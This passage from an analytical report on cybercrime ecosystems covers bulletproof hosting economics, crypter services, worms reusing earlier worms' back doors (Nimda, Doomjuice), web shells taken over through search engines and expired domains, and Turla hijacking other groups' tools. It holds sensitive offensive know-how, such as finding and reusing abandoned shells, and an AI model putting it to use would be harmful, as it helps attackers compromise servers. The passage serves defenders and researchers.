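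MaxiDed's customers had little effect on one another. The marketplace had 6,782 paying customers and took in about $3.4 million, or roughly $500 per customer over seven years. At a 20% fee, the average customer would have contributed about $100 to the marketplace's shared costs. Supply also far exceeded demand. Merchants listed 14,931 server packages that allowed abuse, and customers bought only 3,066 of them. A criminal who stopped renting from MaxiDed would hardly have changed the price or choice available to the others.

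The marketplace depended much more on its merchants. Two of them offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made about 70% of the sales. (The paper's conclusion gives their share as 94%, but an earlier passage gives that figure for five merchants combined.) Removing those two could have disrupted most of the supply, but outsiders did not know they existed.

After paying merchants and hosting companies, MaxiDed had about $280,000 left from the seven years, before salaries and office costs. Noroozian and colleagues argue that even a small rise in costs might have made such a business unsustainable. But MaxiDed's owners kept it open even though it had been losing money since 2017. They also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that rented servers through MaxiDed and never paid the bill of about $400,000. DepFile made nearly $4.4 million in profit over roughly the same period. The researchers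 suggest that the owners may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers for DepFile. If so, raising MaxiDed's costs would not necessarily have closed it, and some of its income supported DepFile instead of lowering customers' prices.

### Sanctions and seizures in 2025 and 2026

Sanctions forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with a host, so they can put pressure on one whose owners live beyond the reach of the police. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served affiliates of the LockBit ransomware. The United States sanctioned Aeza that July and another Russian provider, Media Land, on November 19. Breached.company's *The Bulletproof Fortress* describes the Media Land case.

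A sanction names particular people and companies, so a host may be able to continue under a different name. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions in May 2025 because Russian intelligence services often used its network for cyberattacks. By September, two related hosting companies had taken control of Stark's infrastructure, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Dutch authorities arrested the companies' co-owners in May 2026 and seized 800 servers.

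The action against Virtualine in October 2026 went beyond its name and website. Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers in a data centre in Limburg, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline. Police also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, which may do more lasting damage than the loss of the machines because police will still have the records after customers rent servers elsewhere.

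Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) cites TRM's estimate that Virtualine received nearly a fifth of the illicit payments to the bulletproof hosts TRM tracked in 2026. The payers included the Qilin, DragonForce and INC ransomware gangs. The estimate covers only hosts and payments that TRM could identify, so Virtualine's share of the whole market may have been quite different.

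Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine published an open letter on a second website, writing that it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day. This may have been a bluff to reassure customers, but Silent Push found parts of the Omegatech network still reachable. Those parts had become much less visible to other networks, though, which usually means an operator is in serious trouble.

### How quickly customers moved

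If the operators of many malware families rent from one host, its closure can interrupt all of those families at once. The lasting effect depends on how easily the operators can move to another host.

| Host | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| McColo | Carriers disconnected it in November 2008 | Spam began rising after two weeks and recovered in about four months |
| 3FN | Went offline in 2009 | Spam recovered in less than a month |
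| Real Host | Went offline in 2009 | Spam recovered in two days |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions in May 2025 | Other companies had taken over its infrastructure by September |
| Virtualine | Police seized servers and its main domain in October 2026 | It had a second website within hours, and parts of its network stayed online |

The 2009 figures come from Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), which describes "diminishing returns" from closing hosts. Botnet operators had learned from McColo. For example, according to Silicon UK, they stopped tying their malware to a particular server's fixed internet address, which made it easier to move. But 3FN and Real Host may also have been responsible for less spam than McColo, leaving less to replace.

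The last two rows of the table describe the hosts rather than their customers, so they cannot be compared directly with the spam figures. Virtualine might survive after most of its customers leave, or close while they carry on elsewhere. The police action in November also makes it impossible to isolate the effect on StealC of losing Virtualine.

Some criminals also lose more than others when they have to change hosts. One who runs a fake shop can copy it to another server and lose a few days of business, but a botnet operator can also lose the infected machines if they keep trying to contact a server that no longer exists. Spamhaus expected McColo's former customers to send out more malware to replace machines they could no longer reach, so a closure may cause new infections even as it cuts off control of machines already infected.

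Spamhaus also reported that many of the control servers at McColo had previously been at Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline a few weeks earlier. By the time McColo closed, some of the servers' functions were moving to Russia. Other hosts were available, so losing one disrupted the criminal trade only for a short time, although the disruption could last longer for an operator who had not prepared to move.

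Repeated closures may also have made each host less important. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) describes a more fragmented market after the fall of several dominant providers. If customers are spread among more hosts, closing one disrupts fewer of them. Smaller hosts also have fewer customers to cover their fixed costs, so prices could rise. However, MaxiDed's records suggest that a host that resells other companies' servers has few fixed costs.

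### What crypter services sell

A crypter disguises a finished malicious program by wrapping it in another program. Antivirus companies eventually learn to recognise the disguise, so somebody has to keep changing it. Developers can pay a crypter service to do this while they concentrate on their own malware. The same crypter can wrap many kinds of program, so it may turn up on a password stealer, a loader and a ransomware family whose developers have never met.

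As with hosting, customers share the cost of maintaining the service. They also share the risk that antivirus companies will learn to recognise a popular crypter, in which case every family that uses it may have to wait for a new version.

*ITG23 crypters highlight cooperation between cyber criminal groups* (Hammond, Villadsen and Mühr, 2022) is an IBM study of thirteen crypters. ITG23 is IBM's name for the group behind TrickBot and Conti. The study found the crypters on the group's own programs, including TrickBot, BazarLoader, Ryuk and Conti, and also on Emotet, IcedID, QakBot, Gozi and the MountLocker ransomware.

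The leaked Conti messages show how the service worked. A manager called Bentley ran a team that maintained the crypters and prepared files for other parts of the group and for its partners. In April 2021 the group set up a server, which members called the "build machine", to automate the work. By June, Bentley was telling his superior that all his programmers used it instead of preparing files by hand. They could then concentrate on keeping the disguises up to date.

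One of Bentley's reports, from August 26, 2021, lists 13 wrapped files for "Project Leo", which IBM believes was IcedID, and 26 for three numbered groups. Another message mentions a customer who took 30 to 100 files at a time. The quoted messages do not give a price. Partners may have paid, exchanged favours or received the service for free because their success brought the group more ransomware victims.

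The messages may also show that the group had been helping with Emotet's return for months before TrickBot began to install it. Less than a month after police disabled Emotet in January 2021, Bentley was discussing files for "Veron", whom IBM considers Emotet's contact with the group. Veron planned to start in March, but in May he wrote that part of the code needed rewriting for security, and Emotet did not reappear until November. IBM says only that the messages were possibly about preparing Emotet.

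The crypters remained in use after Conti closed in 2022. IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* found that former Conti members and affiliates behind Royal, Black Basta, Quantum and other operations still had access to them.

Crypter developers have suppliers of their own. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, a service that let criminals test whether antivirus products recognised their files. Investigators linked its administrators to two crypter services. A malware developer could benefit from AVCheck without using it himself if his crypter supplier used it. No public figures comparable to Google's spam counts show how much the seizure slowed AVCheck's customers or how soon they found another testing service.

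### What a shared tool proves

Shared services make it difficult to tell which criminals work together. IBM considered the thirteen crypters it analyzed a strong sign that someone behind a file belonged to ITG23 or partnered with it. That was reasonable because the group ran the service only for itself and chosen partners. A crypter on open sale would be much weaker evidence of such a link.

An analyst who finds the same crypter on two malware families needs to know who could get it before deciding what the finding means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that one gang runs both families, and that a gang with two families uses the same crypter on both half the time. If unrelated families would share a private crypter only 1% of the time, finding it on both raises the chance of a single gang to about 72%. If unrelated families would share a popular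 commercial crypter 25% of the time, the chance rises to only about 10%.

Even a private crypter may lead analysts to the wrong person. Gozi's source code had leaked and no single group controlled it, so when IBM found an ITG23 crypter on a Gozi file, it attributed the file to a distributor that worked with ITG23, not to Gozi's developers. For QakBot, IBM found the crypters on files from both main distributors and took this as a sign that ITG23 was helping the operators themselves, although separate arrangements with the two distributors would look much the same.

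IBM suggests that IcedID's operators ran MountLocker. The two families shared a crypter and had similar code, and criminals had used them together in several attacks. In a leaked message from May 2021, Bentley also mentioned preparing ransomware for "Leo", the person IBM associates with IcedID. Together, these findings support IBM's suggestion much more strongly than any one of them would alone.

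Crypters can also create false evidence that two families infect the same computers. IBM notes that antivirus products often label a file as a different family that uses the same crypter. A company's records might then show both Emotet and IcedID on a computer that had only one of them. Studies that count infections by antivirus label can therefore report facilitation that didn't happen.

Rented servers cause a similar problem. At MaxiDed, customers with the riskiest packages typically rented a server for only a month. If an internet address controls one malware family in March and another in May, it may simply have passed from one customer to another.

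IBM's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem* found links between two newer ransomware groups, including a back door called Supper that both used. Criminals originally protected Supper with the same crypter that Interlock used for its own tools. According to VPNCentral's *Interlock and Rhysida Ransomware Groups Linked by Shared Supper Backdoor*, IBM thought the similarities among the tools might come from shared code or common developers, but the exact relationship between the groups remained unknown.

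## Worms that entered through other worms' back doors, 2001 to 2004

Malware families that share a host or a crypter are connected through a supplier they both pay. In 2001 and 2004, several worms spread through openings that earlier worms had left, with no payment and, in most cases, no sign of contact between their authors. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help, usually by exploiting a flaw in widely used software. The word also covers programs that spread by email, although many of those need someone to open an attachment.

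### The back door that Code Red II left

Code Red II appeared on August 4, 2001, and attacked web servers running Microsoft's Internet Information Services (IIS). It exploited the same flaw as the previous month's Code Red worm, but *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes it as an unrelated program. It infected only servers running Windows 2000 and crashed those running Windows NT.

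Code Red II left a copy of the Windows command program on each infected server where visitors to the website could reach it, so anyone on the internet could run commands on the server. *CodeRedII* (Russell, Maiffret and Permeh, 2001), an analysis dated the day the worm appeared, described this back door. A later worm's author could have learned about it from such reports without contacting Code Red II's author.

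The sadmind/IIS worm had already left the same opening on some servers. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-11 sadmind/IIS Worm* (2001) had warned in May that the worm defaced web pages. Normand (2001), in *Code Red II inspired by both Code Red and sadmind/IIS*, noted that the worm also sometimes left the command program behind, apparently by accident. He suspected that Code Red II's author had taken the idea from sadmind/IIS.

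Installing Microsoft's patch did not necessarily remove the back door. Netcraft (2001), a company that surveys and tests web servers, found in August that many online shops had patched their servers for the first time because of Code Red. But about 12% of the encrypted Microsoft sites it tested for the first time that month had the back door, and their owners might have thought the sites were safe.

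### Nimda's five routes

Nimda began to spread on September 18, 2001, about six weeks after Code Red II. Staniford and colleagues list five ways it reached new machines:

- It emailed itself to addresses it found on an infected machine.
- It copied itself into folders shared over a network.
- It added code to web pages on infected servers, which could infect visitors' computers.
- It attacked flaws in IIS.
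- It searched for the back doors left by Code Red II and sadmind/IIS.

CERT/CC (2001), a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that previewing the infected email was enough to start the worm on some computers.

At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Staniford and colleagues saw connection attempts from machines infected with Nimda rise from almost none to nearly 100 per second in half an hour. Over the following months, the laboratory recorded attacks from 63,000 infected machines. This is probably an undercount, because it included only machines that attacked web servers and missed those that spread Nimda solely by email.

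### How much the back door helped Nimda

These measurements show how fast Nimda spread by all five routes together. CERT/CC published 16 sample requests that Nimda sent to web servers, four of which tried to use Code Red II's back door. The list shows what the worm tried but not what worked, so the share of infections that came through the back door may not have been a quarter.

The owners of the servers that Code Red II infected in August had not kept them patched, so many of those servers may also have had an IIS flaw that Nimda could have used without the back door.

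Netcraft's tests give a rough idea of how much the back door could have helped Nimda. Prettejohn (2001), in *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, reports that among the sites Netcraft first tested in September, about 17% had a flaw of the kind Nimda exploited in IIS and about 9% had the back door. The back door increased the number of sites that Nimda could enter directly by half if no site had both, but by less if some did, and not at all if every site with the back door also had the flaw. The sample was also tiny. Nearly all the September percentages are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that six sites had the flaw and three had the back door.

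Code Red II did not create all the back doors either. Netcraft found the command program on 10% of the sites it first tested in July, before Code Red II existed, and on 13% in August. According to the original CERT advisory, posted to the Bugtraq mailing list, the program was a sign of either Code Red II or sadmind/IIS, so an investigator who found it could not tell which worm had helped Nimda.

The Berkeley laboratory's records of earlier infections don't settle the question either. The laboratory saw attacks from 139,000 machines with Code Red and 125,000 with Code Red II. It saw two of the three worms on 20,000 machines and all three on 1,000. Many of the pairs may have been Code Red and Code Red II, which used the same flaw. The laboratory also identified machines by internet address, and an address can move from one machine to another. Song, who had logged more than 5 million infected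 addresses since September 2001, wrote in *Publishing Nimda Logs == BAD IDEA* (2002) that a list of them was useless for blocking Nimda because they changed so much.

Code Red II's author had programmed it to stop on October 1, but its back doors remained, and Netcraft found them on 11% of the sites it first tested in October. The shutdown therefore provides only a partial removal test, though the other records lack even that. *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reports roughly 5 billion Nimda attempts a day in mid-November, which shows that Nimda did not need Code Red II to be active. The count doesn't show how well Nimda would have spread without the back doors.

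In the formula R = (1 − c)a + cb, a is a program's spread among clean machines and b is its spread among compromised ones. Nimda's a was above zero because it could reach clean machines by email and other routes. Its b was higher than its a because Code Red II's back door let it into some servers whose owners had fixed the flaws it would otherwise have used. Nimda's a was probably above 1, since it could infect ordinary Windows computers that had never run a web server and so could not have had the back door. If so, Nimda would have caused an outbreak even without Code Red II, which made that outbreak larger or faster.

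### Doomjuice's dependence on Mydoom

Mydoom began spreading by email in late January 2004 and infected an estimated 500,000 to 1 million computers, according to Datamation. On each one it opened a network port, a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. Anyone who connected in the right way could send a program for Mydoom to run. Other people noticed within days, and before the end of January Network Computing reported that the security company Symantec was seeing substantial scanning for the port.

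F-Secure, another security company, dates the discovery of Doomjuice to February 9. Doomjuice tried random internet addresses until it found a computer with Mydoom's port open, then sent a copy of itself for Mydoom to run. It used the computers it infected to flood Microsoft's website with requests. An analysis by the security company iDefense, reported in eWeek's *MyDoom.C Slams Into Microsoft.com*, found that Doomjuice did not spread by email, left no back door of its own and had no stop date.

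Doomjuice could not infect a clean machine, so a = 0 and the formula reduces to R = cb. It could never infect more machines than Mydoom had, and it had to find them first. If Mydoom was on 500,000 to 1 million of the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, Doomjuice would reach a victim about once in every 4,300 to 8,600 random addresses it tried, and less often if some victims were switched off or behind a firewall.

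A worm that searches at random spreads more slowly as its targets disappear. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each server infected with the original Code Red found about 1.8 others per hour at the start of the July 2001 outbreak. When the worm became active again on August 1, the rate was 0.7. They concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers by then. Similarly, cleaning half of Mydoom's victims would have roughly halved the rate at which Doomjuice found new ones.

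Mydoom's author had programmed it to stop spreading on February 12, three days after the discovery of Doomjuice. WHTop's *MyDoom Continues to Exploit Backdoor* (2004) cites a warning from the security firm mi2g that the back door would stay open until someone cleaned the machine. Doomjuice could therefore keep spreading after Mydoom stopped, as long as enough machines were still infected with Mydoom. Even after that, the copies of Doomjuice already installed could continue to attack Microsoft.

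Some people were slow to clean their machines, or at least attackers expected them to be. In January 2005, BahdKo reported in *Botnet is back, and some info FYI* that other computers were still sending programs to Mydoom's port.

Nobody knows how many machines Doomjuice infected. Kaspersky's *Author of Mydoom produces a new worm threatening Microsoft* (2004) reported more than 100,000 by February 10, which would be 10% to 20% of Datamation's estimate for Mydoom. But Kaspersky did not explain how it counted them, and Datamation noted that antivirus companies found it harder to measure a worm that did not spread by email.

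### Deadhat closed the door behind it

Deadhat, also called Vesser, appeared on February 7, two days before Doomjuice. It was one of several worms written to remove others. According to F-Secure, it entered through Mydoom's back door and then removed Mydoom. It also opened its own port, but that port accepted programs only from someone with the right cryptographic key, so another attacker could not enter through it as easily as Deadhat had entered through Mydoom's.

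Each machine that Deadhat took from Mydoom lowered c, the share of machines open to both Deadhat and Doomjuice, so Deadhat would have fewer machines left to infect as it spread. Its only other route was to copy itself under tempting names into the shared folder of SoulSeek, a file-sharing program. This made its a slightly above zero, but the route worked only on machines with SoulSeek and needed other users to download and run the files.

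| Worm | Whose back door it used | Other routes | a | What it did to the earlier worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | Code Red II, sadmind/IIS | Email, shared folders, web pages, IIS flaws | Probably above 1 | No known effect |
| Doomjuice | Mydoom | None | Zero | No known effect |
| Deadhat | Mydoom | SoulSeek | Above zero, probably small | Removed it |

Deadhat probably did little damage to Mydoom overall. One user commented on the website of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, that Doomjuice accounted for the overwhelming majority of the traffic he had seen on Mydoom's port and that Deadhat was very rare. This is one person's experience, but there is no better public comparison of the two.

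### Did one person write both Mydoom and Doomjuice?

Besides attacking Microsoft, Doomjuice left a copy of Mydoom's complete source code on every machine it infected. Finished malware does not normally include its source code, the version of a program that its developer writes and edits, so whoever wrote Doomjuice must have written Mydoom or obtained its code from someone who had it.

Kaspersky concluded that the same person had written both Mydoom and Doomjuice and was trying to cover his tracks. Microsoft and the software company SCO, Mydoom's first target, had each offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's conviction. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Datamation that finding Mydoom's source code on a suspect's computer would have been key evidence. After Doomjuice copied that code onto infected computers, the suspect could say that he was another victim.

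This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the code and a likely motive. Someone who had bought the code, stolen it, or received it from the author could also have written Doomjuice. Releasing the code also allowed other people to write new versions of Mydoom, and Eugene Kaspersky, then the company's head of antivirus research, expected them to.

If the same person wrote both worms, Doomjuice was the second stage of a single operation, not an example of unplanned help. TrickBot's later deliveries of ransomware were similar, since they were largely a division of labour within one gang. The formula would describe Doomjuice's spread equally well, because a and b measure what a program can do, regardless of who wrote it. But Doomjuice would not be evidence about whether strangers use each other's leftover access.

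Better evidence comes from the other programs that people sent through Mydoom's port. After Doomjuice appeared, a member of a security mailing list recorded what arrived at the port for 12 hours and collected about 27 files, eight of them distinct. FitzGerald (2004), in *DoomJuice.A, Mydoom.A source code*, replied that he had also seen several kinds of program there, including Mydoom's second version, a couple of new downloaders and a small program that might have been meant to shut Mydoom down. Some of the eight files may have been incomplete copies of others, and the second version may have come from Mydoom's original author. But he is unlikely to have written all the rest, particularly Deadhat, which removed his worm.

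By April 2004, attackers were checking for Mydoom's back door alongside other ways in. Gottschalk (2004), in *Outbreak of a virus on campus, scanning tcp 80/6129/1025/3127*, had seen single addresses try six ports in sequence, including Mydoom's. Nimda's author had also used another worm's back door as one of several possible routes.

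## Web shells that serve whoever finds them

A web shell is a script that an attacker leaves on a hacked web server so that he can run commands there. Strangers can use it in much the same way as Mydoom's back door. Unlike a worm, a web shell does not spread by itself, so the attacker needs a way to put it on the server, such as a flaw in the website's software or a stolen password. He can then control the server by opening the script's address in a browser.

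The simplest shells are one line long and only run commands, while others have thousands of lines and work like a control panel. *No Honor Among Thieves* (Starov, Dahse and colleagues, 2016) examined 481 shells written in PHP, a common language for websites. About two-thirds could read or change the server's files, 59% could run commands on its operating system, and about half could browse its databases. About 12% could send email in bulk. A second attacker who finds such a shell gets these tools along with access to the server.

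### Why a shell outlasts the attack

Installing a security patch does not remove a shell already on the server, just as it did not remove Code Red II's back door. The shell may be one file among thousands, and its author may have disguised the code. When Starov and colleagues tested their 481 shells against 56 antivirus engines, the most accurate engine missed more than a quarter of them.

Hosting companies may not notice a shell either. Starov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers uploaded c99, perhaps the best-known shell, to 22 shared hosting providers and sent commands to the servers as an attacker would. Only one provider identified the shell.

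### How strangers get in

Search engines index shells like other web pages, so an attacker can look for a particular shell by searching for text it contains. One website designer set up three pages that looked like shells to search engines. For six months, tens of attackers a day came looking for them.

Attackers do use the shells they find this way. In a 2013 study, Canali and Balzarotti left 17 shells where search engines would list them. Visitors often used one of these shells to upload their own and then switched to it. The researchers thought the visitors feared that the first shell would alert its creator.

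Some shell authors try to keep strangers out. Of the 481 shells, 76 checked whether a visitor was a search engine or other unwanted program, and most of those returned a "not found" error to Google. About half of the shells had a login feature, but only 71 had it switched on by default. The other 85% of the shells were open to anyone who found them unless the attacker changed the settings.

A password also fails to protect a shell that has a hidden second entrance. Starov and colleagues could get past the login in 77 of the 250 shells that had one. They believed that the shells' creators, or people who had passed on altered copies, had added most of these weaknesses deliberately. Someone who gives away a shell with a hidden entrance can gain access to servers that other people have broken into. Seven of the shells emailed their own address and password to a third party.

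Some of the weaknesses may have spread by accident. Every copy of c99 had the same weakness, and programmers who borrowed its code for new shells copied the weakness too. Researchers have discussed it publicly for years, so anyone who has read about it can now exploit it, not only c99's author.

A stranger can also get in through an expired domain. Many shells contact an outside website when someone opens them, either to report their location or to fetch a picture or script. If that website's domain expires, anyone can register it and receive the requests.

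### Eight weeks of uninvited visitors

To see who responded to these reports, Starov and colleagues built a honeypot, a server meant to attract attackers. They began with 1,449 shells from hacking websites and other researchers' collections. After removing duplicates, broken files and scripts that were not shells, they had 541 they could run.

For eight weeks from May 24, 2015, a program opened each shell three times a day, as an attacker might. The shell was online for about 30 seconds each time. The researchers never published the shells' addresses, so anyone who requested a shell's address had almost certainly learned it from the shell's own report.

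A shell could report in two ways:

- Through the visitor's browser, the shell's page included an image or script from another website. When the browser requested it, the request usually named the page it came from.
- From the server, the shell contacted another machine directly, without involving the visitor's browser.

The study found that 29.2% of the shells contacted outside domains through the browser and 4.8% made connections from the server, to a total of 34 addresses. These percentages include harmless contacts, such as loading a font from Google or using a service that counts visitors, which revealed a shell's location to a company with no interest in using it.

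During the eight weeks, the honeypot received 690 attempts to open shells, from 71 internet addresses in 17 countries. The attempts targeted only 30 of the 541 shells, or about 6%. The visitors received an error message because the shells were no longer there, so the experiment could not show what they would have done with them. Attempts rose until about the middle of the experiment and then fell, perhaps because the visitors gave up.

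These results are dated, and they describe a collection of known PHP shells, many of them already old in 2015, rather than a sample of the shells attackers were using. Browsers have also changed, and many now reveal only the name of the website that requested an image, not the address of the page. A shell's author who relies on such an image can still learn which site someone using the shell has broken into, but he has to find the shell on that site himself.

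### Twenty dollars for someone else's victims

Starov and colleagues also found 11 expired domains that shells still contacted, and registered eight of them. In three months they received 7,461 requests connected with 311 websites or servers, including those of a hospital in Peru and a college in Morocco. The requests often revealed the folders of a hacked site. The researchers did not test whether the shells worked, but they warned the owners.

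A security company repeated the idea on a larger scale almost a decade later. *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, published by watchTowr Labs in January 2025, describes how researchers collected as many shells as they could and registered more than 40 expired domains named in the code, often for about $20 each. More than 4,000 compromised systems then contacted those domains. The systems included government sites in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria and universities in several Asian countries.

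| | Starov and colleagues | watchTowr Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains registered | 8 | More than 40 |
| Compromised sites or systems making contact | 311 | More than 4,000 |
| Most sites linked to one domain or back door | 184 | More than 3,900 |

In both studies, one source produced most of the victims. The back door on the 3,900 sites in watchTowr's study resembled one that Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, had used in 2020. CyberScoop's *Malicious hackers have their own shadow IT problem* says it was seemingly left over from a Lazarus operation. But watchTowr Labs thought other attackers were probably reusing the tool, because the victims did not look like Lazarus's usual targets.

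Old domains can remain useful for a long time. Of the 541 shells that Starov and colleagues studied, 43 contained alturks.com, the domain contacted most often. In 2015 its owner was using it for advertising, but watchTowr was later able to register it. Two other names on watchTowr's list, nettekiadres.com and flyphoto.us, fit the partly hidden names of domains that Starov and colleagues had registered. If they are the same, the earlier researchers let them expire, and a criminal could have bought them before watchTowr did. One of the requests watchTowr received at nettekiadres.com came from the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court.

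watchTowr observed only the requests. It answered them with error messages, sent no commands and described the control it could have taken as theoretical. How much control a domain offered depended on the shell:

- The back door on the 3,900 sites requested an image. This told the new owner of the domain which site was compromised, but he would still have had to find the shell and get past any password.
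- Another shell sent its full address and password, which would have been enough to log in.
- If a shell loads a script from the domain, Starov and colleagues explain, the domain's owner can supply a script that sends commands to the server.

Nearly all of the 4,000 systems came from the first kind of back door, so the total is better evidence of how many locations leaked than of how many servers watchTowr could have controlled. Some requests also came from people trying out shells on their own computers. A shell that reports through a browser sends nothing until someone opens its page, so the count would miss many shells that everyone had forgotten.

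If the domain behind the 3,900 sites cost $20, each site's location still cost only about half a cent. That is less than the cheapest installation in the pay-per-install market of 2010, although a pay-per-install client got a running program rather than just a location.

watchTowr's researchers worried that if they let the domains expire again, somebody else could use them. They transferred them to the Shadowserver Foundation, which agreed to keep them as sinkholes. Neither study found a criminal who had bought a shell's domain for this purpose, though the espionage group Turla has used expired botnet domains in much the same way.

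### Microsoft Exchange in 2021

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released an emergency patch for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The flaws let an attacker take over a server from the internet without a password, and attackers typically used them to install a web shell. Within eight days, the security company ESET had found shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries (ESET, 2021). The true number was higher, because ESET could see only its customers' servers.

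ESET identified more than ten groups that had probably used the flaws. At least five were using them before the patch came out, and many more started the day after. All but one appeared interested in espionage. In some cases, several groups attacked the same organisation.

The later groups didn't need the earlier groups' shells to get in, because any group with a working attack could break into an unpatched server itself. ESET wrote only that it could not rule out that some groups had taken over others' shells.

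ESET's best candidate was DLTMiner, the only group not interested in espionage. DLTMiner was connected with a campaign to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. On March 5, it began installing its software on servers that attackers had already targeted through the Exchange flaws. ESET found no common pattern among the shells on those servers, and thought DLTMiner might be using other groups' shells.

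The shells DLTMiner used show no pattern, which is weak evidence that it took them over from other groups. A group that uploads its own shells often leaves a pattern. Another attacker, for example, targeted about 650 servers between March 3 and 5 and always gave the shell the same name and location. But DLTMiner could have varied the names of its own shells, as at least one group did, according to the FBI (2021), which later found shells that each had a unique name.

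An existing shell became more valuable as owners installed the patch. On an unpatched server, it saved a second attacker some work, though he could have entered anyway, but on a patched server it could be his only way in. In the formula, patching lowers a but has less effect on b.

### The FBI uses the shells to remove them

Owners removed shells from thousands of servers in March, but hundreds of shells remained in the United States at the end of the month. Their unique names may have made them hard to find. On April 13, the Justice Department (2021) announced that a court had allowed the FBI to copy and delete one early hacking group's remaining shells.

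The FBI sent each shell a command that made the server delete the file, and then tried to notify the server's owner. The operation proved that someone other than the group that installed these shells could use them. ESET could not establish as much about DLTMiner, but the FBI's success doesn't show that any criminal had done the same.

The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware. An attacker who had already used a shell to install a second back door could still get in, and so could anyone who knew how to exploit the original flaw on an unpatched server.

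The operation could have served as a removal test. If other groups had depended on these shells, their attacks should have declined more on the cleaned servers than on similar servers that still had shells. The FBI and the Justice Department announced the operation on the day it took place, when it was too early to know its effect on later attacks.

### The second wave against SAP

A 2025 case provides better evidence of reuse. Starting that March, attackers exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform that large organisations use to run business software, and left web shells on the servers. SAP released an emergency patch on April 24. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that security companies Onapsis and Mandiant were tracking hundreds of confirmed victims, including utilities, manufacturers and oil and gas companies.

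The original attackers then went quiet. In early May, Onapsis' *Critical Vulnerabilities in SAP Visual Composer require immediate patching* (2025) reported that other attackers were using the shells left behind to begin new attacks. Onapsis said that it and other companies were seeing this happen, whereas ESET had raised it only as a possibility in 2021.

Onapsis also found that the newcomers were using public information to exploit the flaw and to abuse the existing shells. Defenders publish the names and locations of shells so that system owners can find them, but other attackers can read the same reports, as they could with Code Red II's back door.

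However, the newcomers may have paid for access. Help Net Security's *Compromised SAP NetWeaver instances are ushering in opportunistic threat actors* (2025) suggests that the second wave may confirm an earlier theory that the original attackers were initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access. According to Security Affairs' *Experts warn of a second wave of attacks targeting SAP NetWeaver bug* (2025), the delay between the first intrusions and later activity had also suggested that they were brokers.

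This was a form of paid delivery if the brokers sold the shells, and leftover access if strangers found them. Onapsis called the newcomers "opportunistic", which better fits strangers finding the shells, but the server's records would look much the same in either case. The brokers could also have sold access to some servers while other attackers found the shells on the rest.

It is unclear whether the best-known group in the second wave used other attackers' web shells. Forescout, another security company, named the group Chaya_004 and thought it was probably based in China. Help Net Security lists it among the opportunistic attackers, but in Cybersecurity Dive, Forescout describes it as exploiting the SAP flaw, which it could have done without anyone else's shell.

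### How often attackers reuse a shell

No one appears to have published a figure from 2025 or 2026 for the share of abandoned shells that a second attacker uses. Onapsis did not report how many of the hundreds of SAP victims had a shell that passed from one attacker to another, and watchTowr counted the systems that contacted its domains, not the attackers who took over those systems. The closest figure comes from the 2015 honeypot, which recorded attempts to reach about 6% of its shells. But it tested only one route, and its shells were online for about a minute and a half each day.

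To measure reuse properly, researchers would need a list of shells that their original users had stopped visiting, and records of every later visitor. They would also have to distinguish strangers from the original attackers returning through different internet addresses, and from customers who had bought access from those attackers.

Attackers appear to take the risk seriously. Somebody published a working attack on the SAP flaw on August 15, 2025, with a standard shell that had no password. Onapsis' *Threat Actors Exploiting CVE-2025-31324 After Public Release of Exploit by ShinyHunters* (2025) describes at least five other shells that attackers used instead over the next ten days. One required a seemingly random password, which Onapsis interpreted as a possible attempt to keep out researchers and other attackers.

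Another group uploaded several shells, checked that they worked and then left them alone. Onapsis thought the group might be saving them for later or planning to sell them. In the meantime, anyone else who could find and operate those shells had the same access.

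## Turla's use of other groups' infections

Turla, a Russian espionage group active since at least 2004, is the best documented example of an attacker that reaches its targets through other attackers' infections. Western governments attribute it to Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), which intercepts and decrypts foreign communications. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) accuses the center of targeting French military email accounts since 2017.

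Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) concludes that Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Some of these groups worked for governments and others were ordinary criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists several of the earlier cases, including a 2022 attempt to use a back door belonging to Tomiris, a group based in Kazakhstan.

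### Iranian tools and stolen keys

In November 2017 and January 2018, the NCSC warned that Turla was using two spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus. Further investigation showed that Turla had probably not written either. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), a joint advisory with the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces both programs to Iranian hackers. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) cites the security company Symantec, which identified the Iranian group as APT34, also known as OilRig.

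Turla had broken into the computers from which the Iranians ran their operations. It copied their files and recordings of their keystrokes, which gave it lists of victims, passwords for the group's servers and the code to build its own copies of Neuron. It then used the Iranians' work in several ways:

- It tested the Iranian programs on machines it already controlled, then installed them on new victims.
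- It opened Iranian control panels and ordered infected machines to download Turla's own tools.
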